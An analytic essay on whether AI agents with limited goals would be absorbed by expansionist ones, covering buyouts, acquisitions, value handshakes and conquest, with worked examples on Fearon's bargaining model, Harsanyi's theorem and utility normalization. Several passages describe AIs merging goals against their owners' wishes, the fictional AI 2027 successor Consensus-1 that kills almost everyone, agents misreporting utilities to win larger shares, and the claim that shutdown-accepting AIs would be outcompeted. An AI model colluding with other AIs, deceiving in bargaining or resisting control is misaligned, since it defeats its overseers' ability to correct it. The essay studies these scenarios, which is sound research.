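# Mergers, buyouts and value handshakes among AI agents: would agents with limited goals be absorbed?

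## What it would mean for one AI agent to absorb another

An AI agent is a software system that acts on its own to pursue a goal, such as keeping a warehouse stocked or trading shares for a client. Future agents may control large resources, and they may differ in how much they want as well as in what they want. Some, called satiable here, might have little use for resources beyond a limited amount. Others, called expansionist, might find a use for every further unit of energy, money or computing power. Would a satiable agent survive as a separate agent in a world it shares with an expansionist one?

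Absorption is the end of an agent as a separate holder of resources and goals, however that happens. War is the obvious route, but an agent could also be absorbed peacefully, by selling what it holds, passing to a new owner, or agreeing to a merger.

### The argument from ecology

In ecology, two species that live on exactly the same resources tend not to last together, but species that use different resources compete mostly with their own kind, so a species that becomes rare can grow back. *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (Chesson, 2000) counts this division of resources among the stabilizing mechanisms that lasting coexistence requires. *Competition and coexistence in plant communities* (Adler, Smull and colleagues) tested the prediction on 39 studies of land plants. In 67% of the species pairs, plants harmed both their own kind and the other species, and in those pairs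 competition within a species was on average four to five times stronger than competition between species. Two reviews in the 1990s, with far fewer studies, had found no such pattern. By analogy, a satiable agent that needs little, and needs different things from its neighbours, would have its own niche, and an expansionist agent would gain little by pushing it out.

Some writers have applied the analogy to AI. In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the AI model Claude, Ugo Bardi expects a boundary like the treeline on a mountain, where trees give way to grass. AI systems would move to deserts and then to space, where solar power is plentiful, and leave people most of the cooler land. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) offers some experimental support. Its learning agents spread into separate niches under competition alone, even with no explicit reward for doing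 so. This happened only when the winner took everything, because milder competition let the learners hedge across niches. The result also covers only what agents become good at, and a specialist can still want more without limit.

A weakness of the ecological argument is that it needs both sides to limit themselves. In the standard two-species model that Adler and colleagues set out, α₁₂ is the harm that each individual of species 2 does to the growth of species 1, and α₂₂ is the harm it does to the growth of its own species. Species 1 can recover from rarity among an established population of species 2 only if α₁₂ is smaller than α₂₂. In one of their examples, a large plant limits itself strongly (α₁₁ = 0.1), while a small plant limits itself weakly (α₂₂ = 0.01) and harms the large one at α₁₂ = 0.02. When the large plant is rare, its growth is proportional to 1 − 0.02/0.01, or −1, so it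 dies out, even though each large plant slows its growth five times as much as each small one does. An expansionist agent resembles the small plant because its own size hardly slows its growth. The comparison is loose, since agents, unlike plants, can plan, but it suggests that limited goals don't protect an agent unless its neighbour also leaves its resources alone.

A second difficulty is that software agents and their owners might be able to buy competitors or merge with them, which living things cannot do, apart from a few organisms that fuse. Grass, for example, cannot sell its patch of sunlight to a tree. A separate niche protects a species from crowding, but an agent with its own niche could still be absorbed if it or its owner preferred to accept an offer.

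### Limited and unlimited goals

Whether an agent would accept such an offer depends on how much it values what it would give up. Theorists usually describe this with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A commuter who only wants to get home quickly could score a 20-minute route as -20 and a 30-minute route as -30. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems would be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, which is one reason theorists describe future AI systems this way.

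A bounded goal is one whose utility has a maximum that no amount of resources can exceed. A student who cares only about an exam mark has a bounded goal, because no amount of tuition can lift the mark above 100. An agent with a bounded goal might still have to use up a galaxy to come near its maximum, which would be terrible for anyone nearby. A satiable agent has a bounded goal and can come close to the maximum with modest resources. The standard everyday example is oxygen, which appears in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface but stops thinking about air once there is enough, and few people stockpile canisters.

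An expansionist agent's utility keeps rising as it gains resources. In the simplest case, utility rises in proportion to resources, as it would for a collector who values the thousandth stamp as much as the first. The agent's goal can be compatible with the goals of others. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would please both, but the two are probably at odds if either project might fail for lack of energy.

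A satiable agent's holdings can be divided into a core, the resources it needs to come near its utility ceiling, and a surplus, which is everything else. Suppose the agent holds 1,000 units of resources and its utility from R units is 1 − e^(−R/10), which has a ceiling of 1. It reaches 0.99 with 46 units. If that counts as near the ceiling, the core is 46 units and the surplus is 954, and the whole surplus adds only about 0.01 to its utility. A sale is plausible because an expansionist agent whose utility is proportional to resources would get far more from the same surplus, over 95% of the utility it would get from all 1,000 units.

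The cut-off of 0.99 is a convention, but Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes a procedure that could be used to measure such a thing in practice. It looks for a payment that an AI model values roughly the same as a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome. If the neutral outcome scores zero, that payment is worth 0.99 of the best cheap outcome. Redwood, an AI safety group, designed the procedure for a different purpose, to keep models with unintended wants cooperative. A small trial on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was inconclusive. In one of two samples, the model reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for completing the task. In the other, it refused both options, and it generally denied having preferences of its own. It is unclear whether present models have wants stable enough for anyone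 to work out a core from them.

The idea that the core would be small also faces a serious objection. The If Anyone Builds It supplement imagines an AI that wants only to paint one particular car red. Even this AI could keep spending resources to make extra sure the car was red and to build defences against anyone ever painting it blue. If the agent cares about certainty and safety, that spending belongs to its core, which could grow until little surplus remains. But an agent can prefer more resources and still be satiable. The agent in the numerical example prefers 1,000 units to 46, but only by a hundredth of its whole range. The size of the core therefore depends on how much the agent values each further layer of defence, which could be a lot if it expects attack.

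### Four routes to absorption

An agent can lose its separate existence by four routes, which differ in what changes hands and in whose agreement the change requires.

| Route | What changes hands | Who must agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyout | The agent's resources; its goals stay the same | The agent, if it holds resources in its own right; otherwise its owner |
| Acquisition | Ownership of the agent | The owner |
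| Value handshake | The goals, and with them control of both sides' resources | Both agents, and any owners who can stop them |
| Conquest | Everything, by force | Nobody on the losing side |

A buyout is closest to an ordinary sale. The satiable agent in the example might sell its 954 surplus units and keep the other 46, at any price above its reservation price, the least it would accept. Its goals would stay the same. The buyout would amount to absorption only if the agent also sold the 46 units, because it would then have no means of pursuing its goals.

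In an acquisition, the buyer deals with the firm or person that owns the agent, and afterwards decides what the agent does. Existing institutions already support this route, since AI agents today generally own nothing in law. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) describes agents as making decisions to serve the interests of their stakeholders, and in an acquisition it is the owner's wants that decide whether the agent is sold. Suppose an agent runs the irrigation on a farm and its only goal is healthy crops. If its owner is an investor who always wants more, the owner will sell once the price exceeds the expected earnings, whether or not the agent's goal is already met. Owners can also refuse to sell. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* notes that the discount-voucher company Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and that by 2012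 the stock market valued it at less than that. Owners who refuse, known as holdouts, often expect to gain when others sell.

Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) argues that acquisition could go very far. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Human companies tend to stop growing at some size because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. If every worker were a copy of one AGI loyal to the chief executive, most of the costs that come from differing aims would vanish, including monitoring, office politics and the withholding of information, and the company could take over much larger parts of the economy. The AGI would not need an explicit utility function. The argument is theoretical and covers only the costs of size that come from differences in values. A giant firm might still have other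 problems, such as relying on a single design whose blind spots every copy shares.

In a value handshake, two agents agree to replace themselves with one that pursues a mix of their goals. Wei Dai (2008) proposed a deal of this kind between AIs in *trade or merge?*, and the essayist Scott Alexander later described a version in which the agents' relative strength sets the mix. The agents need to agree on the weights and on a normalization, which is the scale used to measure their two utility functions before adding them. Although both agents consent to the exchange, their owners might well object, since someone who bought an agent to water crops has little reason to let it rewrite its purpose.

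Conquest is the only openly involuntary route, but the possibility of it affects the other three. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites political scientist James Fearon's argument that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated division to a fight, with each side's share roughly matching its chance of winning. A party's disagreement point is what it gets if no deal is made. A weak agent facing a strong and aggressive one may have a disagreement point close to nothing, and it would then accept terms it would have refused in safety, so the deal would be voluntary only in a limited sense.

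A strong agent might still hold back from taking everything. Henry Thompson (2025) models an acquisitive superintelligence that could prey on humanity and finds three reasons for restraint. If people can flee to a rival superintelligence, the rivals have reason to compete for them. A superintelligence with a monopoly has a lasting stake in what people produce. One with no long-term stake may still prefer to trade on credit, because people can withhold future output. All three reasons depend on the weaker party producing something the stronger one wants, so they would give less protection to a satiable agent that holds valuable resources but produces little. A note on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), describes a different kind of protection. Hard problems seem to be easier to pose than to solve, which appears to let some weaker entities coexist with stronger ones. For example,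 a small computer can encrypt a file that a far larger one cannot decrypt. It is less obvious how this would protect land or a power station.

### Three possible outcomes

The routes are ways an agent might be lost or diminished, and the same route can lead to different outcomes. Theory, experiments, biology and the history of firms are all relevant to judging which of three outcomes is most likely.

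An agent is fully absorbed when nothing separate of it remains. It may have sold its core, come under a buyer's direction, merged its goals with another agent's in a value handshake, or lost a war. Judged by the agent's own goal, some of these outcomes are worse than others. After a value handshake, its goal still has some weight in what the successor does, and the successor might satisfy it almost fully, because a bounded goal can require few resources. After an acquisition, the goal survives only as long as the buyer finds it useful.

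The agent may instead shrink to a small secure holding, giving up the surplus but pursuing the same goal with nearly the same success. The holding's security matters as much as its size. Chimpanzees still hold some forest, and many people work to protect them, yet the If Anyone Builds It supplement points out that they are endangered because people also want land and wood. A powerful neighbour still gives up a little by leaving a small holder alone. Bardi presents his treeline as peaceful coexistence, but it also looks more like this outcome than like undiminished survival, because his future humans keep their territory but are fewer, short of minerals, and possibly back to farming.

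The comparison with species sharing a habitat most naturally suggests coexistence at full size, in which the satiable agent keeps both its core and its surplus. Where trade is possible, this is also the hardest outcome to explain. The satiable agent would be holding 954 units that hardly matter to it, next to a neighbour that wants all of them. Something would have to prevent the sale: a law against it, an owner who holds out, a buyer with nothing the agent wants, or the agent's fear that the neighbour, once it had grown, would come back for the remaining 46.

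## The theory of merging two agents' goals

An agent that fears its neighbour's growth could agree to a value handshake, rather than selling or refusing to sell, and so have a say in what the neighbour becomes. People have no real equivalent, since nobody can combine two sets of wants into one new person. The case for expecting handshakes among AIs began with a comparison to companies.

### Why AIs might merge where companies trade

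Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge, and in 2008 Dai compared the two options by their overheads. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, the losses caused when the people who run an organisation have their own aims. Those losses continue as long as the merged company exists.

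Two AIs face the same choice, but merging may be much easier for them. Dai imagined them building a third AI to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI would have no other aims, so there would be no lasting agency costs. The original AIs would need to check only once, during construction, that it would pursue the agreed goal, and Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Trade would be no easier than before. He inferred that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one that maximises a weighted average of all the original goals.

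If that is right, separate agents would normally be absorbed, whether or not their goals are satiable. But the argument depends on each AI having a utility function to average, which may not be true of neural networks. It also doesn't establish how much agents would gain by merging. An agent that wants nothing from its neighbours has no reason to accept even the small downside of a merger. Dai himself noticed another limit, which applies to minds that can't merge outright. They could each rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change, but that process might stop at two large blocs because nobody would be left to act as the third party between them.

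Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) considers those left outside the merger. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live comfortably off their property among far more capable robots, provided that the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people. Dai replied that AIs able to merge wouldn't need law among themselves, so people couldn't count on it surviving. A satiable agent living quietly on its core would be in the same position as Hanson's retired humans. Dai also pointed out that an AI built to let a person shut it down or alter it could not, it seems, merge with one that lacked this feature. If merging is a large part of what makes AIs competitive, the controllable AI would fall behind.

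### How a value handshake would work

The best-known version of the idea comes from Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*. LessWrong, a forum where much of this theory developed, uses a passage from it to explain the term "value handshake". In his example, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks, and the two meet in the middle. If they fight, each risks being wiped out. Both would spend resources on weapons, the winner might end up weak enough for a third party to attack, and the loser might destroy everything out of spite or strategy. Since both can predict who would win, they also don't need to fight to find out. So if they agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, they rewrite themselves as a successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander thinks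 this is better than giving each AI its own part of the universe, because the successor could put every resource to its best use without further trading and would present a united front to outsiders.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The agents estimate who would win a fight and what the fight would cost.
2. They turn the estimate into weights, having agreed on a normalization, which is a hard problem in itself when one goal is bounded and the other is not.
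3. They design a successor that pursues the weighted mix, and each of them checks the design.
4. They hand over their assets and shut down, or overwrite themselves with copies of the successor.

AI 2027, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes how two AIs could design a shared successor and hand over control to it. In 2029, an American and a Chinese AI end an arms race by proposing this successor, Consensus-1, which they design together. The public believes that Consensus-1 will want both countries to flourish, but it inherits the two AIs' goals, which differ from what their makers intended, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone. AI 2027 argues that the design would be easy for anyone who had already learned to make a superintelligence follow a written specification, because a treaty is such a specification. The AIs replace their machines gradually, and each side watches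 the other's. If a side reneged after converting 30% of its machines, it would have to fight those machines as well as all of its opponent's. This deterrent is weakest at the beginning, when hardly any machines have been converted.

The follow-up, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes a looser kind of merger. Two AIs, Deep-1 and Agent-4, form a joint entity out of hundreds of thousands of copies of both, so that neither can defect, apparently without blending their goals. Later that month, the company that hosts them freezes every copy of Agent-4, which shows how easily an owner could undo such a deal. Two American AI companies also merge in the story. The smaller company's shareholders receive 40% of the combined firm, but the larger company's model becomes the only flagship, and the goals of the smaller company's model count for nothing.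 In a value handshake, the 40% would have gone to those goals. Both scenarios are fiction and are evidence only of what their writers find plausible.

### Why a deal beats a fight

Alexander's reasons for settling correspond exactly to the argument about states mentioned earlier, from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100 points, the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning it all, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever wins. The stronger side expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so it will accept any share above 50. The weaker side expects 40 − 10 = 30, so it will concede anything up to 70. Both sides therefore do better by settling than by fighting if the stronger side gets between 50 and 70 points.

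In general, if side A would win a war with probability p and the war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, both prefer peace to war when A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. This range is as wide as the war's total cost, so there is always room for a deal if fighting costs anything. Raising the stronger side's chances to 90% moves the range to between 80 and 100 without narrowing it. According to an IGCC essay (2025), power affects who gains more in a settlement, but not how likely war is.

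The result depends on each side's attitude to risk. Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling, and notes that a dislike of risk widens the range of deals both would accept. For a satiable agent, this effect can be very large. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, whose utility from R units is 1 − e^(−R/10), has a 60% chance of winning all 1,000 units in a war that uses up no resources. Winning would bring it almost to its maximum utility of 1, so the war is worth about 0.6 to it, the same as a guaranteed 9.2 units. It would rather take 10 units than fight for 1,000, even though it is the favourite. An expansionist opponent with utility proportional to resources would give up as much as 600 units to avoid the fight. Both sides would therefore accept a wide range of deals, including some that would leave the satiable agent with far less than its strength would suggest.

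A preference for risk can remove the range of deals that both agents would accept. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Brian Tomasik gives the example of an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size. If M is the total amount of matter, a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth M²/2 to this agent, while a guaranteed half is worth M²/4, so the agent would rather gamble. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

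Disagreement about the odds is a more ordinary obstacle. In another of Fearon's examples, two sides dispute $100 and a war costs each of them $20. If both are certain of winning, each expects to net $80 from war, so no division of the $100 can satisfy both. In the 60–40 case, where each side loses 10 points by fighting, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 120%. If each thinks it has a 60% chance, the only possible deal is an even split. Fearon argues that rational sides disagree about the odds because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it. A value handshake gives them a stronger reason to do so, because the estimated odds would set the weight of each side's goals in a successor that might last forever. Alexander avoids the problem by supposing that both AIs know the odds and agree on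 them. Being good at prediction would help, but an AI could still be wrong about something its rival had deliberately hidden.

### Harsanyi's theorem and its limits

The usual justification for giving the successor a weighted sum of the two goals is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, present it for two parties who share one machine. A policy, meaning a full plan of what the machine does in each situation, is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one party better off without making the other worse off. According to the theorem, if the parties have the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises

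w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

for some fixed weights w₁ and w₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the two utility functions.

The reason is geometric. Each policy is a point on a chart, with the first party's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the second party's on the vertical axis. If the machine can choose between two policies at random, it can reach every point on the straight line between them, so the reachable points form a shape with no dents or holes. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of this shape. The weights come from the slope of a straight line that touches the edge there without cutting through the shape.

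The argument assumes that each party judges gambles by their expected utility, that the parties share the same beliefs, and that the machine can randomise. It doesn't determine which weights are fair or what scale to measure the utilities on. It also doesn't guarantee that a machine told to maximise a weighted sum will do what its parents intended. Suppose that each unit of matter can become one paperclip or one thumbtack, and that each of Alexander's AIs values its product in proportion to the quantity. A successor that maximises 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks will make no thumbtacks, because every unit of matter scores 0.6 as a paperclip and 0.4 as a thumbtack. With equal weights, every split scores the same. Asking for a 60–40 mix of products is therefore different from asking for 60–40 weights, and the thumbtack AI should check which one the contract contains. The parents could get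 the mix by writing the split into the design, or by having the successor maximise paperclips^0.6 × thumbtacks^0.4, which is highest when 60% of the matter goes into paperclips.

### Two mergers that rational agents would refuse

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gives two cases in which a weighted sum fails. It was published less than two months after Dai proposed that AIs would merge.

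In one example, an AI scores 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another AI has the same goal for staples. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they ruin each other in a war or take half the universe each. Both goals are bounded, but neither agent is satiable, because each needs 60% of the accessible universe. Suppose a merged AI would have a 95% chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it tried, and a 94% chance of reaching the staple goal. If it weighted the two goals equally, it would always pursue paperclips, so the staple AI would foresee this and refuse to merge. The staple AI would want the merged AI to have a nearly even chance of pursuing staples, but under standard decision theory, no agent can prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to each of those outcomes.

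One repair is to toss the coin before building the successor. The two AIs build a pure paperclip maker if it lands heads and a pure staple maker if it lands tails. The paperclip AI then has a 47.5% chance of success and the staple AI 47%, which is far better for both than dividing the universe evenly. Either successor is an ordinary, rational maximiser. Critch and Russell's model allows for this, since they assume that a machine can choose between policies at random at the outset and stick to the result. Fearon suggests the same remedy for disputes over things that cannot be divided, and notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts, but he admits that states rarely manage it. Probably no one before the Franco-Prussian War thought of having the rival candidates for the Spanish throne take turns.

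With this repair, however, the agent that loses the toss is fully absorbed. The successor doesn't pursue the loser's goal at all, so the loser has every reason to back out before the handover. Satiable agents would seldom need to take this risk. Two agents that each need a core of 46 units can both come near their ceilings with less than a tenth of the 1,000 units in the earlier example.

In Dai's other case, two AIs have different beliefs. They find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 units of utility and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% confident in its own guess at the combination, but the guesses differ because the AIs started from different priors, the beliefs they held before seeing any evidence. On its own, each AI would try its guess, because the expected utility of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than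 2. A merged AI with the average of their priors would give each guess a probability of about 0.45. It would try neither, because 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 is less than 2. The original AIs can foresee this, so they would refuse to merge. Dai concluded that standard decision theory describes individuals, and that AIs which represent groups may need a broader idea of rationality.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

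Unlike a coin toss, a later result helps with Dai's safe. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) derived what a machine must do to be Pareto-optimal for two players with different beliefs. It must judge how well an action serves each player by that player's own beliefs, and shift its priorities over time toward the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Under this rule, the merged AI would judge each guess about the safe by the beliefs of the AI that made it, so it would pay to try both.

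Critch and Russell illustrate the shift in priorities with an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An even split would give each 20. They could instead make what is in effect a bet, instructing the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each would then expect 0.9 × 30 = 27.

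No robot with fixed weights can carry out this plan. The whole cake is worth 30 to Alice, and half is worth 20 to each of them, so the robot will give her all of it only if her utility has a weight of at least two thirds. To give Bob the whole cake when it is green, his utility needs at least two thirds as well, but the two weights sum to one. A robot can carry out the plan if its weights shift. It starts with a weight of one half on each utility, and when the cake turns out to be red, it multiplies Alice's weight by the 0.9 probability she gave to red and Bob's by his 0.1. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are now 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. The robot then gives Alice the whole cake, because that scores 27, while an even split scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3.

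If two agents disagree about the world, their relative influence can therefore keep changing after a handshake. Suppose that they start with weights of 60 and 40, and that the weaker agent assigns each of the next five observations half the probability that the stronger agent does. The ratio of their weights doubles with each observation, rising from 1.5 to 48, which leaves the weaker agent with about 2% of the total. Absorption could thus continue long after the merger, under terms that the weaker agent accepted because it expected its own predictions to be better.

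How much this matters depends on how much two AIs would still disagree when they merged. Fearon cites Harsanyi's view that rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs. If so, two AIs that pooled their data first would have no differences in belief to bet on, and the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem would be enough. Tomasik also expects very rational agents to have little trouble with factual disputes. Critch and Russell assume instead that some disagreement persists even after each side knows what the other believes, as it does between Dai's two AIs, which have different priors. Nobody knows which assumption would fit advanced AIs, but separately trained systems that had to make a deal quickly might well not have time to reconcile all their beliefs.

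### What agents with linear goals can gain

Gains from compromise are easy to find when each side cares most about the first few units it gets. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's main example, people who want to preserve wild ecosystems face people who want to end the suffering of wild animals. Each side has an even chance of total victory, which it values at 100. If each concedes what matters least to it, both can get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50. Two expansionist agents whose utility is exactly proportional to resources value every unit equally, so they have no minor concerns to concede. If every resource serves both goals equally well, a deal saves them only what they would have spent or lost in a war.

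Two agents can gain more from merging if they need different resources. An AI that makes paperclips needs planets with iron and carbon, and one that runs simulations needs the energy of stars, so each could give up what the other uses better. Ordinary trade would achieve this too, and a merger would add only the saving in transaction costs that Dai described. The agents could also look for something to make that serves both goals, like the red cubes in the earlier example. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that the gain from this has a low limit. If two parties own a galaxy each and find a way to make both galaxies almost perfect by both standards, each has only doubled what it could have had alone. A hundredfold gain would need something close to ideal for a hundred different value systems at once, which probably doesn't exist.

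Forethought, a research organisation, finds much larger gains in goods that everyone values a little. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as some shared good, such as a civilisation of flourishing people, and places no value on simulations of anyone else. Acting separately, each would use their galaxy to simulate themselves. If they all agree to produce the shared good instead, each person gets a million galaxies' worth of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain. They gain even though everyone's utility is linear.

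The gain depends on how many take part. If only two people made the same agreement, each would get two galaxies' worth of the shared good, which is worth 0.002 of what they gave up. Two agents benefit only if each values the shared good more than half as much as its own favourite. This gain is therefore a weak reason for two AIs to merge but a strong one for a large population, as long as they have a goal in common. A satiable agent that cares only about the stock in its warehouse has nothing to contribute to such an agreement or gain from it.

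A large population also has a free-rider problem, which weakens Dai's inference that a whole society of AIs would merge. If one galaxy of self-simulations is worth 1 unit, an agent that joins the other 999,999 gets 1,000 units of value. An agent that stays out gets 1,000.999, with 999.999 from the shared good that the others produce and 1 from its own galaxy. Merging would prevent free-riding among the members, because the successor would hold all their resources, but each agent would still do slightly better by staying out while the rest merged. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would make voluntary contracts good enough to solve this, but found it surprisingly difficult. New technology might even make the problem worse, since an agent could alter itself to stop valuing the shared good and so avoid contributing to it. Governments have traditionally dealt with free-riding by taxing everyone,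 but a merger that everyone had to join would no longer be voluntary.

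## What happens when a bounded goal is added to an unbounded one

A satiable agent might still consider a value handshake, perhaps because it expects to lose a war. It would then have to agree with its partner on a normalization, which sets how the two goals are scaled before they are added. When one goal is bounded and the other isn't, that choice alone can decide whether the bounded goal survives.

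Suppose the merged agent has 1,000 units of resources. It spends x units on the satiable agent's goal, which yields utility B(x) = 1 − e^(−x), and the remaining y = 1,000 − x units on the expansionist agent's goal, which yields utility linear in y. B has the same shape as the curve in the earlier example, but this satiable agent needs a tenth as many resources, so 4.6 units bring it to 99% of its maximum utility. The merged agent maximizes the sum of the two utilities.

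### One sum, two answers

If the linear utility is y itself, one point per unit, the merged agent maximizes 1 − e^(−x) + 1,000 − x. Moving resources to the bounded goal adds utility at the rate e^(−x), which is 1 when x is zero and lower for any larger x, while the linear goal always loses 1 point per unit moved. Total utility is therefore highest when the bounded goal gets nothing. Even the first whole unit would add only 0.63 points to the bounded goal's utility.

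If the linear goal is instead scored as y/1,000, owning everything is worth 1 point rather than 1,000, and each unit moved to the bounded goal lowers the linear score by 0.001. The merged agent keeps moving units until e^(−x) has fallen to 0.001, which happens at x = ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The bounded goal reaches 1 − 0.001 = 99.9% of its ceiling, and the linear goal gets 993.1 units, or 99.3% of its maximum.

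The expansionist agent is the same in both cases, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number changes none of the choices its owner would make alone. The functions y and y/1,000 therefore describe identical preferences. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord (2020) point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that two people's utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka.

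More generally, if the linear term is ky and k is below 1, the bounded goal gets ln(1/k) units and falls short of its ceiling by k.

| Linear term | Units for the bounded goal | Bounded goal, % of ceiling | Linear goal, % of maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| y/2 | 0.7 | 50% | 99.9% |
| y/10 | 2.3 | 90% | 99.8% |
| y/100 | 4.6 | 99% | 99.5% |
| y/1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% | 99.3% |
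| y/1,000,000 | 13.8 | 99.9999% | 98.6% |

Across the whole table, the expansionist agent's outcome varies by only 1.4 percentage points, while the satiable agent's varies over its full range. The weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open matter much less here than the choice of scale. If the expansionist agent is stronger and gets a weight of 60 against 40, the bounded goal still receives 6.5 units on the y/1,000 scale and nothing on the y scale.

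Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018) describes the same effect in someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. If this person adds up the theories' utilities, a theory that counts total welfare will outweigh one that counts average welfare whenever an option creates enough people, even if the person thinks the total theory is very unlikely. A third theory, which multiplies average welfare by two to the power of the population, would outweigh both. Armstrong concludes that the utilities need to be normalized in some way before they are added.

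### Rules for choosing the scale

The simplest rule normalizes by range, setting each side's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. In the example, this gives y/1,000 and therefore 6.9 units. In *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, Pivato (2007) argues that, among solutions that don't depend on the scales the parties start with, this one offers each person the highest expected utility over a random series of future bargains, at least for certain kinds of series. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that the rule also prevents an agent from outweighing the others by reporting enormous utilities.

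The range rule doesn't prevent subtler lies. Suppose the expansionist agent claims that it needs exactly 998 units, with no value in getting fewer and no added value in getting more. The merged agent can then give it 998 units, which scores a full point for the expansionist side and leaves the bounded goal with 2 units and a score of 0.86. If the agent claims to need 999.5 units, the bounded goal drops to 39% of its ceiling. Armstrong reports that no normalization is immune to lying if it always reaches Pareto-optimal outcomes and makes nobody a dictator. Agents that could inspect each other's code would be less vulnerable to such lies.

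Another objection is that the range depends on how much there is to divide. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make it in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe people could ever affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using the range rule to weigh an unbounded moral view against a bounded one would have had to cut the unbounded view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call absurd.

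In the merger, the amount the bounded goal receives grows slowly with the size of the pool. It gets ln N units from a pool of N, which is 6.9 units out of 1,000 and 27.6 out of a trillion. The amount used for safety grows much faster. Under the range rule, the merged agent values the whole pool and the complete fulfilment of the bounded goal at one point each, so it will give up about 1% of the pool to raise the bounded goal's chances by one percentage point. That is 10 units out of 1,000 but ten billion out of a trillion, so an expansionist agent would have good reason to object.

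Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer to equalize the variance, a measure of how widely each side's utility spreads around its average. They consider two formal versions of the idea that every side should have an equal say, and equalizing variance is the only rule they can derive from reasonable assumptions in both. To apply it, the agents need to agree on how likely each outcome is. If every split of the 1,000 units is equally likely, the satiable agent is close to its ceiling in nearly all of them, so its utility hardly varies and the rule scales that utility up. The bounded goal then gets about 9.5 units. If the only possible outcomes are that one side or the other takes everything, with equal chances, the bounded goal gets 6.9 units again.

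Engineers could build such a rule into a learning system. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applied it to agents that choose a series of actions under several ethical theories. Earlier work hadn't specified which variance to equalize in that case. Armstrong worries that the result can change with details that both sides consider irrelevant, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. He finds that the crude range rule has better formal properties. Equalizing variance also doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) constructs a two-player case in which one player should expect to lose from the compromise.

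John Nash's bargaining solution doesn't require choosing a scale. It picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement point. Rescaling either utility multiplies every product by the same number, so it doesn't change the outcome. If both sides get zero without a deal, the merged agent maximizes (1 − e^(−x))(1,000 − x). The maximum is where e^x = 1,001 − x, which again gives about 6.9 units.

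Changing the disagreement point can change the answer a lot or hardly at all. If each side would otherwise keep 500 units in safety, the Nash solution leaves them there, because with a single resource neither can gain except at the other's expense. If they would instead fight a war that each has an even chance of winning and that destroys 100 units, the satiable agent's disagreement point rises to a utility of 0.5 and the expansionist's to 450 units. The bounded goal still gets only 7.0 units, a tenth of a unit more than before, because the satiable agent has so little use for more.

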